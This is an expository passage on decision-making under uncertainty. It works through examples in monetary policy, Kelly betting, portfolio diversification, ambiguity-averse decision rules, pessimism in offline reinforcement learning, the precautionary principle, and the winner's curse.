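If λ and α are both 1 and the bank knows a exactly, it should remove half of the excess inflation. If a has a standard deviation of 0.5, the bank should remove 56 per cent. Uncertainty about a favours doing more because it multiplies the excess inflation the bank leaves in place, whereas uncertainty about b favours doing less because it multiplies the bank's response.

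If λ is zero, the bank removes all the excess inflation whether or not it is sure of a. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) explains that Söderström's result also disappears when the bank gives no weight to output. This had seemed to conflict with a 1979 paper by Roger Craine, who found a stronger response with only one target. Pinkwart traces the conflict to how Söderström measures inflation, as a deviation from its long-run average, while assuming that persistence is independent of the shock to that deviation. If persistence is instead independent of the shock to inflation itself, the shock to the deviation contains part of the uncertain persistence, so the two are correlated. With a positive inflation target, the bank should then set a higher interest rate than it would under certainty, even if it cares only about inflation. A different correlation could reverse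 this, so the bank cannot tell which way to move from the size of the uncertainty alone.

The best response also depends on the objective in richer models. *Optimal discretionary policy and uncertainty about inflation persistence* uses a model estimated for the euro area and finds that a stronger response may be best for some central bank objectives. Rules that guard against the worst model, instead of averaging over models, can also lead to stronger action.

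Caution can also defeat itself when other people anticipate it. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, accept Brainard's rule as generally wise, but argue that it misleads a central bank that takes the public's expectations as given. If firms and households expect a weak response to inflation, they expect more inflation, which makes the bank's task harder. According to Banque de France's summary, *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), the bank ends up responding as strongly as it would have without caution, with inflation further from its target. If people take time to learn about the shock, the bank can start cautiously but must eventually respond in full.

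### How much to stake on a signal

A gambler who bets repeatedly also has to choose an amount. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the best stake for long-run growth in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Suppose a bet at even odds wins with probability p, and the gambler stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, her growth rate approaches

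$$g(f) = p\ln(1 + f) + (1 - p)\ln(1 - f)$$

This is highest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives

$$f^* = 2p - 1$$

A gambler whose signal is right 90 per cent of the time should therefore stake 80 per cent of her wealth, while one whose signal is right 60 per cent of the time should stake 20 per cent. At these stakes, the first gambler's wealth grows by about 45 per cent per bet in the long run and the second's by about 2 per cent. If the second gambler copied the first and staked 80 per cent, her wealth would shrink by about 25 per cent per bet.

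This kind of caution depends on the gambler's goal. With the 60 per cent signal, staking 80 per cent of her wealth raises her average wealth by 16 per cent a bet, because a few very large gains outweigh many near-total losses. If she cared only about average wealth, she would stake everything. Kelly's rule suits someone who wants the highest long-run growth rate or values wealth by its logarithm.

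Staking too much does more harm than staking too little. For the second gambler, a stake of 10 per cent keeps about three quarters of the best growth rate, while a stake of 40 per cent makes the growth rate slightly negative. If she chose her signal because it had the best record among many, the optimizer's curse will have inflated its apparent accuracy, which may lead her to stake too much. If she is unsure how accurate the signal is, she should use its average accuracy, as Jill should with a laboratory test of uncertain reliability.

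### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

An investor who divides money among many assets must decide how much to put into each using noisy estimates. The textbook method estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculates the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. This tends to put too much money into assets whose past returns were lucky. The alternative is to ignore the estimates and put an equal share into each asset.

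DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared splitting money equally among the assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. They measured return relative to risk, the certain return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and how much trading each strategy needed. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split. Optimisation could have produced better portfolios with accurate estimates, but estimation errors more than cancelled the gain.

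They also calculated that, with figures typical of the US stock market, the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to do better with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data.

This is strong evidence against trusting an optimisation based on noisy estimates, but weaker evidence for shrinkage, because several of the 14 models already used shrinkage and did not consistently beat equal shares either. The conditions also favoured equal shares. Many of the assets were themselves portfolios of stocks, so an even split was already well diversified. An investor choosing among individual companies could lose more by ignoring the differences between them.

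### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim accepts that Smith and Winkler's remedy removes the curse, but asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. A less-informed agent may have no idea how much options of this kind usually vary, and she needs to know this more than the expert does. In the earlier example, both agents estimate the option at +3 and the safe act is worth 1. If the prior still has a mean of 0 but its standard deviation is unknown, the expert should take the option when that standard deviation is above 0.35, and the less-informed agent only when it is above 1.41. A rough guess may be enough for the expert but leave the less-informed agent undecided.

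Taking the estimate at face value doesn't solve her problem, because that amounts to assuming a prior with unlimited spread, on which a value of a million is as plausible as 3. But she can often estimate the prior from other options. The nine noisy labels on the boxes of coins have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. That leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so nearly all the variation is noise. Shrinking the label of 60 accordingly, towards the labels' average of 48.6, gives 49.4. Someone who knew nothing about the boxes beforehand could therefore have worked out that the box marked 50 was the better choice. The margin is small, however, and nine labels give only a rough estimate of the variance.

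Estimating the prior and the individual values together is a form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler use this kind of analysis, as does a 2007 article on decision trees. If the agent has only one option to assess, she can look at past studies in the same field. *Default informative priors for effect sizes* (2021) describes a method that collects many past estimates, each divided by its standard error, removes the spread that noise alone would produce, and rescales what is left to fit the new estimate.

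In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein described a way to shrink three or more independent, equally noisy estimates without using a prior. Their method lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are, but the estimate for a particular option may get worse, including the option the agent cares about most.

All these methods require more than one estimate, and an agent who estimates a prior from other cases also needs those cases to be comparable to hers. A business might resemble thousands of other start-ups in its finances but only three in its technology, and the two groups could give very different priors. If shrinking her estimate towards either group's average leads to the same choice, she doesn't have to pick a group. If the choices differ and she has no good reason to prefer one group, she doesn't have a single prior she can trust.

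## Choosing without a probability you can trust

An agent who trusts no single prior may still be confident that a probability lies within a range. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under this kind of ambiguity, some more cautious than others.

Suppose a treatment is worth +100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, while doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability of success, treating has an expected utility of 200p − 100, so the action threshold is 0.5. An expert puts p between 0.7 and 0.8, but a less-informed doctor can say only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.9.

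For the expert, treating is worth between 40 and 60, so it beats doing nothing at every probability in the range. For the less-informed doctor, treating could be worth anything from −20 to 80. At the midpoint of her range, 0.65, treating would be worth 30, but she has no evidence that favours the midpoint over 0.45 or 0.85.

### Judging an act by its worst case

Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which he developed for statistics in the 1940s, compares acts by their worst results. If u(a, s) is the utility of act a in state s, the agent chooses the act with the highest value of

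$$\min_s u(a, s)$$

Treating is worth −100 at worst and doing nothing is worth 0, so both doctors leave the patient untreated. The expert would do the same even if the treatment were 99.9 per cent certain to succeed, because the rule does not depend on how likely failure is.

Under maxmin expected utility, the agent instead works out an act's expected utility at every probability in her set C, and ranks acts by the lowest figure:

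$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} EU_p(a)$$

The expert treats because treating scores 40, while the less-informed doctor does nothing because her score for treating is −20. If C contained every probability from 0 to 1, the rule would be the same as Wald's.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the standard justification for this rule in 1989. They proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she followed the rule. Most of the conditions also belong to expected utility theory. For example, she must prefer an act that is at least as good in every state. The main difference is how she may treat hedges.

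Suppose the probability that the treatment works ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet that pays +100 on success and −100 on failure has a lowest expected utility of −20, and so does the opposite bet. If a fair coin decides which bet she gets, her expected utility is zero whether or not the treatment works. She therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet, although she is indifferent between the bets. This violates the independence condition of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the condition only when the third act has the same result in every state, since such an act can't hedge anything. They also require that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either.

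The theorem gives an agent who accepts these conditions a reason to use the rule with some set of probabilities, but she can't use it to choose the set, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive C from her preferences rather than her evidence.

### Measuring an act against the best one available

Leonard Savage proposed judging an act by how much the agent might lose by not choosing something else. The regret of an act at probability p is the shortfall between its expected utility and that of the best act at p. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the act with the smallest value of

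$$\max_{p \in C}\Big[\max_b EU_p(b) - EU_p(a)\Big]$$

If the less-informed doctor treats, her regret is greatest at p = 0.4, where doing nothing would have been better by 20. If she does nothing, her regret is greatest at p = 0.9, where treating would have been better by 80. She should therefore treat, as the expert does.

She can lower her maximum regret by randomising. If she treats with probability q, her regret is 20q at p = 0.4 and 80(1 − q) at p = 0.9. Her maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at q = 0.8 and gives a regret of 16. A health authority with many such patients could apply this by treating four fifths of them. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, shows that when three or more treatments are in contention, the minimax regret rule may instead give everyone the same one.

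Minimax regret is attractive because it guards against missing a large benefit as well as against causing harm. A common objection is that adding an option can change the agent's choice even if she rejects the new option. Suppose a second treatment becomes available that is worth +300 if the first would fail and −200 if the first would succeed. At p = 0.4 it is worth 100, and at p = 0.9 it is worth −150. If the doctor cannot randomise, the maximum regrets are now 120 for the first treatment, 100 for doing nothing and 230 for the second treatment. She switches from the first treatment to doing nothing, although she rejects the second treatment. A defender can answer that the new option changes what she stands to lose by choosing the first treatment, which is what regret measures. But an agent who wants to know whether the first treatment is better than doing nothing has reason to find this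 answer unsatisfactory.

### Penalties in place of a fixed range

The rules so far treat every probability inside the range alike and ignore those outside it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a more gradual rule from control theory. The agent starts with a best guess q, considers every other probability too, and adds a penalty that grows with its distance from q:

$$V(a) = \min_p \Big\{ EU_p(a) + \lambda R(p\,\|\,q) \Big\}, \qquad R(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

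R is the relative entropy, which is zero when p equals q. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, so a small λ represents a strong fear that q is wrong. Solving the minimisation gives

$$V(a) = -\lambda \ln E_q\big[e^{-u/\lambda}\big]$$

Suppose the less-informed doctor's best guess is 0.65. With λ = 1000, the minimum is at p = 0.60 and treating is worth about 25, but with λ = 100, the minimum moves to p = 0.20 and treating is worth about −17. She treats only if λ is above about 162.

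The second formula shows that this multiplier rule ranks acts exactly as expected utility would with the same guess q and a more risk-averse utility function. So in a choice like this one, nobody could tell from her behaviour whether she distrusted the probability or disliked the risk.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed another gradual rule, the smooth model, in 2005. The agent gives each probability p in her set a weight μ(p), works out the expected utility at each, and averages a concave function φ of the results:

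$$V(a) = \sum_p \mu(p)\,\varphi\big(EU_p(a)\big)$$

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with the average probability. The more φ curves, the more she dislikes acts whose expected utility varies across the set. Suppose she gives equal weight to 0.4 and 0.9, and φ(x) is −e^(−x/k). Treating is then as good to her as a sure gain of about 8 if k = 50, but as bad as a sure loss of about 6 if k = 20.

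The table gives the value of treating under each rule that assigns one. Each doctor's best guess is the midpoint of her range. For the smooth model, she gives equal weight to the two ends of that range.

| Rule | Expert | Less-informed doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's maximin | −100 | −100 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 40 | −20 |
| Multiplier rule, λ = 1000 | 46 | 25 |
| Multiplier rule, λ = 100 | 5 | −17 |
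| Smooth model, k = 50 | 49 | 8 |
| Smooth model, k = 20 | 48 | −6 |

The smooth model usefully separates what an agent believes (μ) from how much she dislikes ambiguity (φ). But it needs the weights μ, and an agent who trusted them could use them to average the probabilities and maximise expected utility.

### Where the range comes from

The range often reflects how many cases a doctor has seen. If the expert has records of 288 patients and the treatment worked for 216, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 0.70 to 0.80. If the less-informed doctor has seen it work for 9 of 14 patients, her interval is about 0.39 to 0.89.

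However, the 95 per cent confidence level is only a convention. At 50 per cent, the second interval shrinks to between 0.56 and 0.73, and maxmin expected utility then favours treating. The recommendation changes at a confidence level of about 74 per cent, so the doctor needs a reason to choose one level over another.

Brian Hill, a decision theorist, suggests that the set of probabilities an agent uses should depend on the stakes. In his model, the agent has a series of nested sets, and the larger the set, the more confident she is that it contains the right probability. She applies maxmin expected utility to one of these sets, using a larger one when the stakes are higher. The doctor might treat with 50 per cent confidence if success and failure were worth only +1 and −1, but require 95 per cent and decline if they were worth +100 and −100. Under the other set-based rules, as under expected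 utility, multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change the choice. Hill treats the link between stakes and required confidence as part of the agent's own attitude, so two doctors with the same evidence can still choose differently.

Another approach, which Charles Manski developed in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), applies minimax regret to the whole procedure of running a trial and then deciding, so it doesn't require choosing a confidence level. Suppose the less-informed doctor knows nothing about p. Without data, the best she can do is toss a coin, which has a maximum regret of 50. If she can observe 14 patients first, she should toss a coin if exactly half recover and treat if more than half do, so she treats if 9 recover. With this rule, her expected regret is at most about 4.6, whatever p is.

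In *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) derives exact minimax regret rules for several trial designs. These rules are often close to choosing the treatment with the better sample average, but can differ substantially from it in small samples. He also finds that unless the doctor assumes in advance that similar patients respond similarly, the rule uses only data on patients exactly like the one she is treating. If she records enough details about each patient, no two are exactly alike, and she ends up ignoring the trial. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) studies the case where a patient's characteristics can affect the outcome, but only within a known limit. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2022) uses maximum regret to evaluate doctors' common shortcut of using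 an estimated probability of illness as if it were the true one.

All these methods assume that the right probability is somewhere in the set. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Their agent has a set Q of models that she takes seriously, but fears that every one of them is wrong. She therefore also considers probabilities outside Q, with a penalty for their distance from the nearest model in it:

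$$V(a) = \min_p \Big\{ EU_p(a) + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q) \Big\}$$

If λ is infinite, she considers only the models in Q, and the rule is maxmin expected utility. If Q contains only one model, the rule becomes the multiplier rule. For the expert, whose models range from 0.7 to 0.8, treating is worth 40 if λ is infinite, about 36 if λ is 1000, and about −7 if λ is 100. So an expert who is worried enough that all the models are wrong will leave the patient untreated, even though treating is better under every model.

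Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues justify the rule in two steps. Each model gives its own ranking of acts under the multiplier rule, and the agent can safely prefer one act to another if all of these rankings agree. When they disagree, she still has to choose, and the full rule is a cautious way to do so. The approach separates doubt about which model is right from doubt about whether any of them is. It does not determine λ, so the agent has to choose it herself.

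### Learning from records that cannot grow

Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related problem called offline reinforcement learning, in which a program must learn a policy from a fixed set of records without trying anything new. The records may cover some acts well and others hardly at all.

Suppose one act has an average result of 0.8 over 4 trials, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another has an average of 0.7 over 400 trials. A learner using the lower-bound rule subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each average and picks the act with the higher score. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials n, so a simple version of the rule subtracts 1/√n. The first act scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the second scores 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, so the learner picks the second.

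The lower-bound rule resembles the shrinkage in the last section, but it only lowers estimates, while shrinkage can also raise low ones. It needs a multiplier for 1/√n instead of a prior. With a multiplier below about 0.22, the learner would pick the first act. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) connects the rule with preferences that satisfy uncertainty aversion. In this example, the rule amounts to maxmin expected utility with a confidence interval as the set.

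*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (2022) includes a short proof of what the rule guarantees. Let V be an act's true value and L its lower bound, and suppose that no lower bound is above the true value. If a\* is the best act and â is the one the learner picks, then

$$V(a^*) - V(\hat a) \;\le\; V(a^*) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; V(a^*) - L(a^*)$$

The first step holds because L(â) is no higher than V(â), and the second holds because the learner picked the act with the highest lower bound. So the learner's loss is at most the amount by which the rule underestimates the value of the best act. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that uncertainty about the other acts does not raise this limit.

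For 95 per cent confidence in both of the averages above, a standard inequality gives a multiplier of about 1.48. If the act with 400 trials is the best, the learner loses at most about 0.15. If the act with 4 trials is the best, that bound on the loss rises to about 1.48, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show how badly a learner can do by picking the act with the highest average reward in its records. In their example, the best act always gives a reward of 0.5, and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a poor act was tried only once and happened to give 1, its average is 1 and the learner picks it. They prove that even when about nine tenths of the records concern the best act, such a learner can fall nearly 0.3 short of the best act's reward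 on average, however many records there are. Under the lower-bound rule, if the best act makes up at least a fraction 1/C of N records, the average shortfall is at most of the order of √(C/N), ignoring logarithms. When C is 2 or more, no rule can guarantee a substantially better rate. Picking the most common act does better when the best act makes up more than half the records, but fails completely when the best act makes up less than half.

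Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a similar result for sequences of decisions. They divide a learner's loss into three parts. One part, which they call spurious correlation, arises because the errors that make a policy look good also lead the learner to choose it, as in the optimizer's curse. They show that subtracting a valid allowance for uncertainty at each step removes this part. The remaining loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take. For a class of problems with linear structure, they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

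These guarantees support caution less strongly than they may appear to. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compare rules that add α/√n to each average, where α is negative for a cautious rule, zero for a rule that takes the averages at face value, and positive for an optimistic rule. They prove that all three kinds have nearly the best possible worst-case loss if α is not too large in either direction. But the cautious rule does well on problems where the records cover at least one good act thoroughly, while the optimistic rule does well on problems where they cover all the bad acts thoroughly.

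Xiao and colleagues nevertheless give a reason to favour caution. Suppose the records cover m of k acts thoroughly, with those m chosen at random, and contain one trial of each of the others. The cautious rule then has the better guarantee with a probability of at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This bound is a half when one of two acts is well covered, but over 99 per cent when five of ten are. Their simulations agree. The argument is stronger if the records come from competent people, who are likely to have chosen good acts often. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the lower-bound rule works well in such cases partly because it relies on the preferences of whoever produced the data.

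A learner can also be cautious in more than one way. Suppose act A is worth 50 in one possible world and 0 in another, while act B is worth 48 in the first and 100 in the second. She could find the world where the best result is lowest, which is the first, and take the best act there, which is A. She would then get 0 if the second world is the real one. If she instead compares each act's worst case, she takes B, giving up 2 in the first world to avoid losing 100 in the second. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) finds that a common method in offline learning has the same flaw as the first rule and proposes a more robust method.

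If the learner can keep experimenting, acts she has rarely tried become more attractive, because trying them can reveal that they are good. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts this case with the one where she cannot experiment. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a learner who starts with fixed records and can then collect more. A lower-bound rule suits her if she will act only briefly, and an upper-bound rule if she will act for longer.

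### Possibilities nobody has listed

Using a range of probabilities still requires the agent to have listed everything that could happen. The treatment might have an effect that neither doctor has thought of, so neither can give it a probability.

They may still be able to estimate how often such surprises occur. Suppose 2 of the last 50 new treatments caused a serious harm that nobody had foreseen, and that a harm of this kind would be worth −1000. A 4 per cent chance of such a harm lowers the expert's value for treating from between 40 and 60 to between −2 and 18. At some probabilities in the expert's range, treating is now worse than doing nothing. Doing nothing might also bring surprises, but they are probably rarer, because doctors have seen many untreated patients.

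The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend this kind of reasoning. They argue that an agent can infer from past surprises that her list of possibilities is incomplete, even though she cannot say what is missing. She can then follow a rule of thumb that avoids acts likely to bring unpleasant surprises. Further analysis of the possibilities on her list could not remove this reason for caution. The inference depends, though, on how well earlier cases compare with the present one. Surprises can also be pleasant, so an agent who has failed to foresee more cures than harms in the past would have a reason to be bolder.

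In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also discuss agents who know that they are unaware of something. They dispute reverse Bayesianism, a popular theory of how such agents should change their minds, under which discovering a new possibility leaves the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. For example, a doctor who first learns that some infections resist the drug may have good reason to think success less likely relative to failure. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, an agent cannot assume that the next discovery will leave her present odds unchanged, even the odds between outcomes she already knows about.

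### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is environmental policy's rule for acting without firm probabilities. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, trace it to German law and a series of North Sea conferences. The first conference, in Bremen in 1984, concluded that governments must not wait for proof of harm before acting. In 1992 the Rio Declaration adopted a narrower version, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich interpreted as a claim about learning over time. Henry and Henry object that the principle is about the lack of reliable probabilities, which matters even if nobody expects to learn anything.

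They define a non-precautionary planner as one who considers only acts whose results have well-established probabilities and maximises expected utility among those. They prove that this rule is not optimal for a wide class of preferences. In the treatment example, the chance of success is uncertain for both doctors, so a non-precautionary doctor would ignore the treatment and do nothing. For the expert this is a mistake, because treating is better at every probability in the expert's range. Understood this way, the precautionary principle is only that weak evidence is not a sufficient reason to disregard an act, so it does not always favour inaction.

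Henry and Henry also describe an investment whose chance of a catastrophe or a windfall depends on which of two scientific theories is true. Its expected payoff is +4 under one theory and −4 under the other. A hedged version removes the ambiguity and has an expected payoff of −4.5 under both. They call the hedged version the intuitively precautionary choice. But if the payoffs measure utility, even an agent who follows maxmin expected utility should prefer the unhedged investment, because its worst expected payoff, −4, is still better than the −4.5 that comes with removing the ambiguity.

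A stronger version of the principle forbids any activity until someone proves it harmless. Henry and Henry consider this excessive, partly because failing to invest in renewable energy is also a choice with possible harms, though not ordinarily called an activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the strong version forbids every option, including regulation. A workable principle therefore needs to compare the ambiguous harms of acting with those of not acting, as the rules for ambiguity attempt to do.

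Gollier and Treich (2008), in *Precautionary principle*, suggest that ambiguity aversion and the effects of irreversibility and expected learning may support the principle. They are more doubtful about its use in practice, because interested groups can exploit a lack of evidence and governments can use the principle to justify protectionism.

### Refusing information and abandoning plans

Good's theorem assumes an agent with a single probability for each state, and an agent who uses maxmin expected utility may rationally refuse free information. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives an example that goes back to Teddy Seidenfeld. The agent puts the probability that Germany will win the next football World Cup between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone will also toss a fair coin. She can bet that either Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany loses and the coin lands tails. She wins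 1 euro if she is right and loses 1 euro if she is wrong. Her only alternative is to pay 50 cents.

Before the toss, the probability of a match is exactly one half, whatever Germany's chances are, because the coin is fair and independent of the football. The bet is worth 0, so she takes it. If she sees heads, the events match only if Germany wins, which has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The bet is now worth −80 cents at its lowest, so she pays the 50 cents instead. If she sees tails, she reasons in the same way about Germany losing and pays again. Since she can foresee this, she would rather not see the coin. When a precise probability spreads into a range like this, statisticians call it dilation.

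The example also shows that she does not follow her own plan. Before the toss, she prefers to keep the bet however the coin lands, but after the toss she abandons it whichever way the coin landed. Her tastes have not changed, and she has learned only what she expected to learn.

Defenders of the rule have several replies. In Marciano Siniscalchi's 2011 theory of choice under ambiguity, the agent recognizes that her preferences may change and plans for it. She takes her future choices as given and picks the best course open to her, which may mean not looking at the coin. On this view, the refusal is sensible because seeing the coin means losing the chance to bet on even odds. A resolute agent could instead look at the coin and keep the bet as planned, but she would be choosing an act that her rule now ranks below another.

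In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a third solution, restricting the sets of probabilities that the agent may use. Her set must let Germany's chances differ between heads and tails, so that any probability she might hold after one result can be paired with any she might hold after the other. The probability of a match then ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 even before the toss. She pays the 50 cents at once, and seeing the coin doesn't change her decision. Her choices are consistent over time, but only because she no longer believes that the coin is independent of the football.

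Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that such results count against the whole approach. They say that if avoiding ambiguity is rational, then refusing information or being swayed by irrelevant past costs can be rational too, which most economists would consider absurd. They also deny that the sets of probabilities in these theories are beliefs in the usual sense, because there is no satisfactory account of how to update them. In their view, people who avoid ambiguous bets are misapplying a habit that protects them in ordinary life, where someone may have rigged the odds.

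In the same year, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler took the opposite view, arguing that it is not always rational to satisfy Savage's conditions, because doing so requires precise probabilities even where the agent cannot justify them. An agent who arbitrarily picks 0.65 will be consistent over time, but she cannot explain why she did not pick 0.45. So the less-informed doctor has to choose between a rule that may conflict with her later choices and a probability that she cannot defend.

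The updating objection is harder to answer. Suppose the doctor tries to represent complete ignorance by admitting every prior, including those that make success or failure almost certain. If she updates each prior by Bayes' rule, her probabilities will still range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after any number of patients, because some priors are strong enough to outweigh the evidence. To learn anything, she must exclude some priors at the start. The statistician Peter Walley suggested limiting each prior's influence to that of a fixed number of imaginary patients. If the limit is 2, then after 9 successes in 14 cases her range is 9/16 to 11/16, or 0.56 to 0.69, and she treats. If the limit is 6, the same evidence gives a range of 9/20 to 15/20, or 0.45 to 0.75, and she does not treat. Maxmin expected utility is especially sensitive to such choices because moving the lower end of her range across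 0.5 reverses her decision, even if the rest of the range barely changes.

### When the worst case calls for stronger action

Guarding against the worst case can also mean taking stronger action. In 2002, Marc Giannoni studied a central bank that is unsure of the parameters of its economic model and wants the interest-rate rule with the best worst-case result. He found that the bank should generally respond more strongly to inflation than it would if it were certain of them.

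In the earlier example of inflation that may persist, the bank removes half of the excess when it is sure of the persistence factor, and 56 per cent when it is unsure and minimises its average loss. If the factor could be 0.5 or 1.5 and the bank instead minimises its greatest possible loss, it prepares for 1.5 and removes 69 per cent.

Even the case for Brainard's smaller dose depends on averaging. In the earlier example, where each unit of policy lowered inflation by either 0.5 or 1.5, a bank that minimises its largest possible miss should choose the full dose of 1 instead of 0.8. The full dose misses by 0.5 in either case, but a dose of 0.8 would miss by 0.6 if the policy had the weaker effect.

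An individual doctor can face the same reversal if leaving a patient untreated is the more ambiguous option. Suppose a well-studied treatment cures half of all patients, while the chance of recovery without it is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. Under maxmin expected utility, the less-informed doctor treats, because a known 0.5 chance of recovery is better than a worst case of 0.2. An expert who knows that 80 per cent of patients recover on their own does not treat.

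## Dealing with people who know more

In most of the problems so far, the less-informed agent has faced nature, which does not react to her choice as a seller or a rival would. Someone who knows more than she does may accept her offer only when the offer is a mistake. So before she acts, she has to consider what she would learn if her act took effect. This can make the safe act right even when her own estimate favours the risky one.

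### Buying from someone who knows the value

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) devised an extreme example of this in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*. A buyer can make one offer for a company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owners, depending on the results of an oil exploration project, and every value in that range is equally likely. It would be worth 50 per cent more to the buyer. The owners will know the value when they decide, and they will accept any offer that at least matches it. Thaler (1988) reprints their 1985 version of the problem in *The Winner's Curse*.

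A typical buyer reasons that the company is worth 50 on average to its owners and 75 to her, so an offer of 60 should benefit both sides. But the owners accept 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. The companies she can buy for 60 are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to her, so she loses 15 on average when her offer succeeds. In general, an offer of b succeeds with probability b/100 and buys a company worth 0.75b to her on average. Her expected profit is

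$$\frac{b}{100}\,(0.75b - b) = -\frac{b^2}{400}$$

which is highest when b is zero. She should offer nothing, even though the company is worth more to her than to its owners at every value above zero. An expert who knew the value would offer exactly that and gain 25 on average.

The owners' knowledge, not the buyer's own ignorance, explains this caution. If the owners were as ignorant as she is, they would sell for 50, and she would gain 25 on average. If they know the value, the same offer loses her 6.25 on average, even though her information is the same in both cases.

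The advice to offer nothing also depends on how much more the company is worth to the buyer than to its owners. If it is worth k times as much, an accepted offer of b buys a company worth kb/2 to the buyer on average. When k is above 2, offers are profitable on average, and the best one is 100, which the owners always accept.

Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 unpaid people and to 66 who could win or lose money. Thaler reports that over 90 per cent of each group made a positive offer, and most offered between 50 and 75. Practice helped little. In a 1987 study, 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and saw the company's value after each one. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

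One explanation is that buyers neglect what the owners know. In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a theory called cursed equilibrium, in which a player correctly predicts how often others will take each action but ignores how those actions depend on what they know. A buyer who makes this mistake fully knows that an offer of b succeeds with probability b/100, but still values the company at 75. She maximises (b/100)(75 − b) and offers 37.5.

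Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this explanation by removing the owners. Subjects made a bid and then turned over one of 100 cards numbered from 0 to 99. If the bid at least matched the number, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions, close to the prediction of 37.5, even though there was no other person whose knowledge the subjects could have neglected. Only 8 to 40 per cent of bids were zero.

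When half the cards showed 0 and half showed 99, the proportion of zero bids rose to between 30 and 59 per cent. Charness and Levin then presented this kind of choice to other subjects as a set of lotteries, describing a bid of 99 as an even chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. About 80 per cent of these subjects chose correctly. Charness and Levin conclude that people struggle to work out in advance what they could infer from a future event, such as a successful bid. If so, a buyer might protect herself by writing down what her offer would earn at each possible value.

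### The winner's curse

Bidders for the same prize can make this mistake even if none knows more than the others. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the winner's curse in 1971, when they noticed that oil companies were earning poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. If a tract is worth the same to every company, the company with the highest estimate tends to win it. The winner therefore learns that its rivals thought the tract was worth less.

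Suppose each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 of the true value. The highest of n estimates is then too high by 10(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 6 with four bidders and 7.5 with seven. So a bidder with more rivals should lower her estimate by more, although she also needs a higher bid to beat them.

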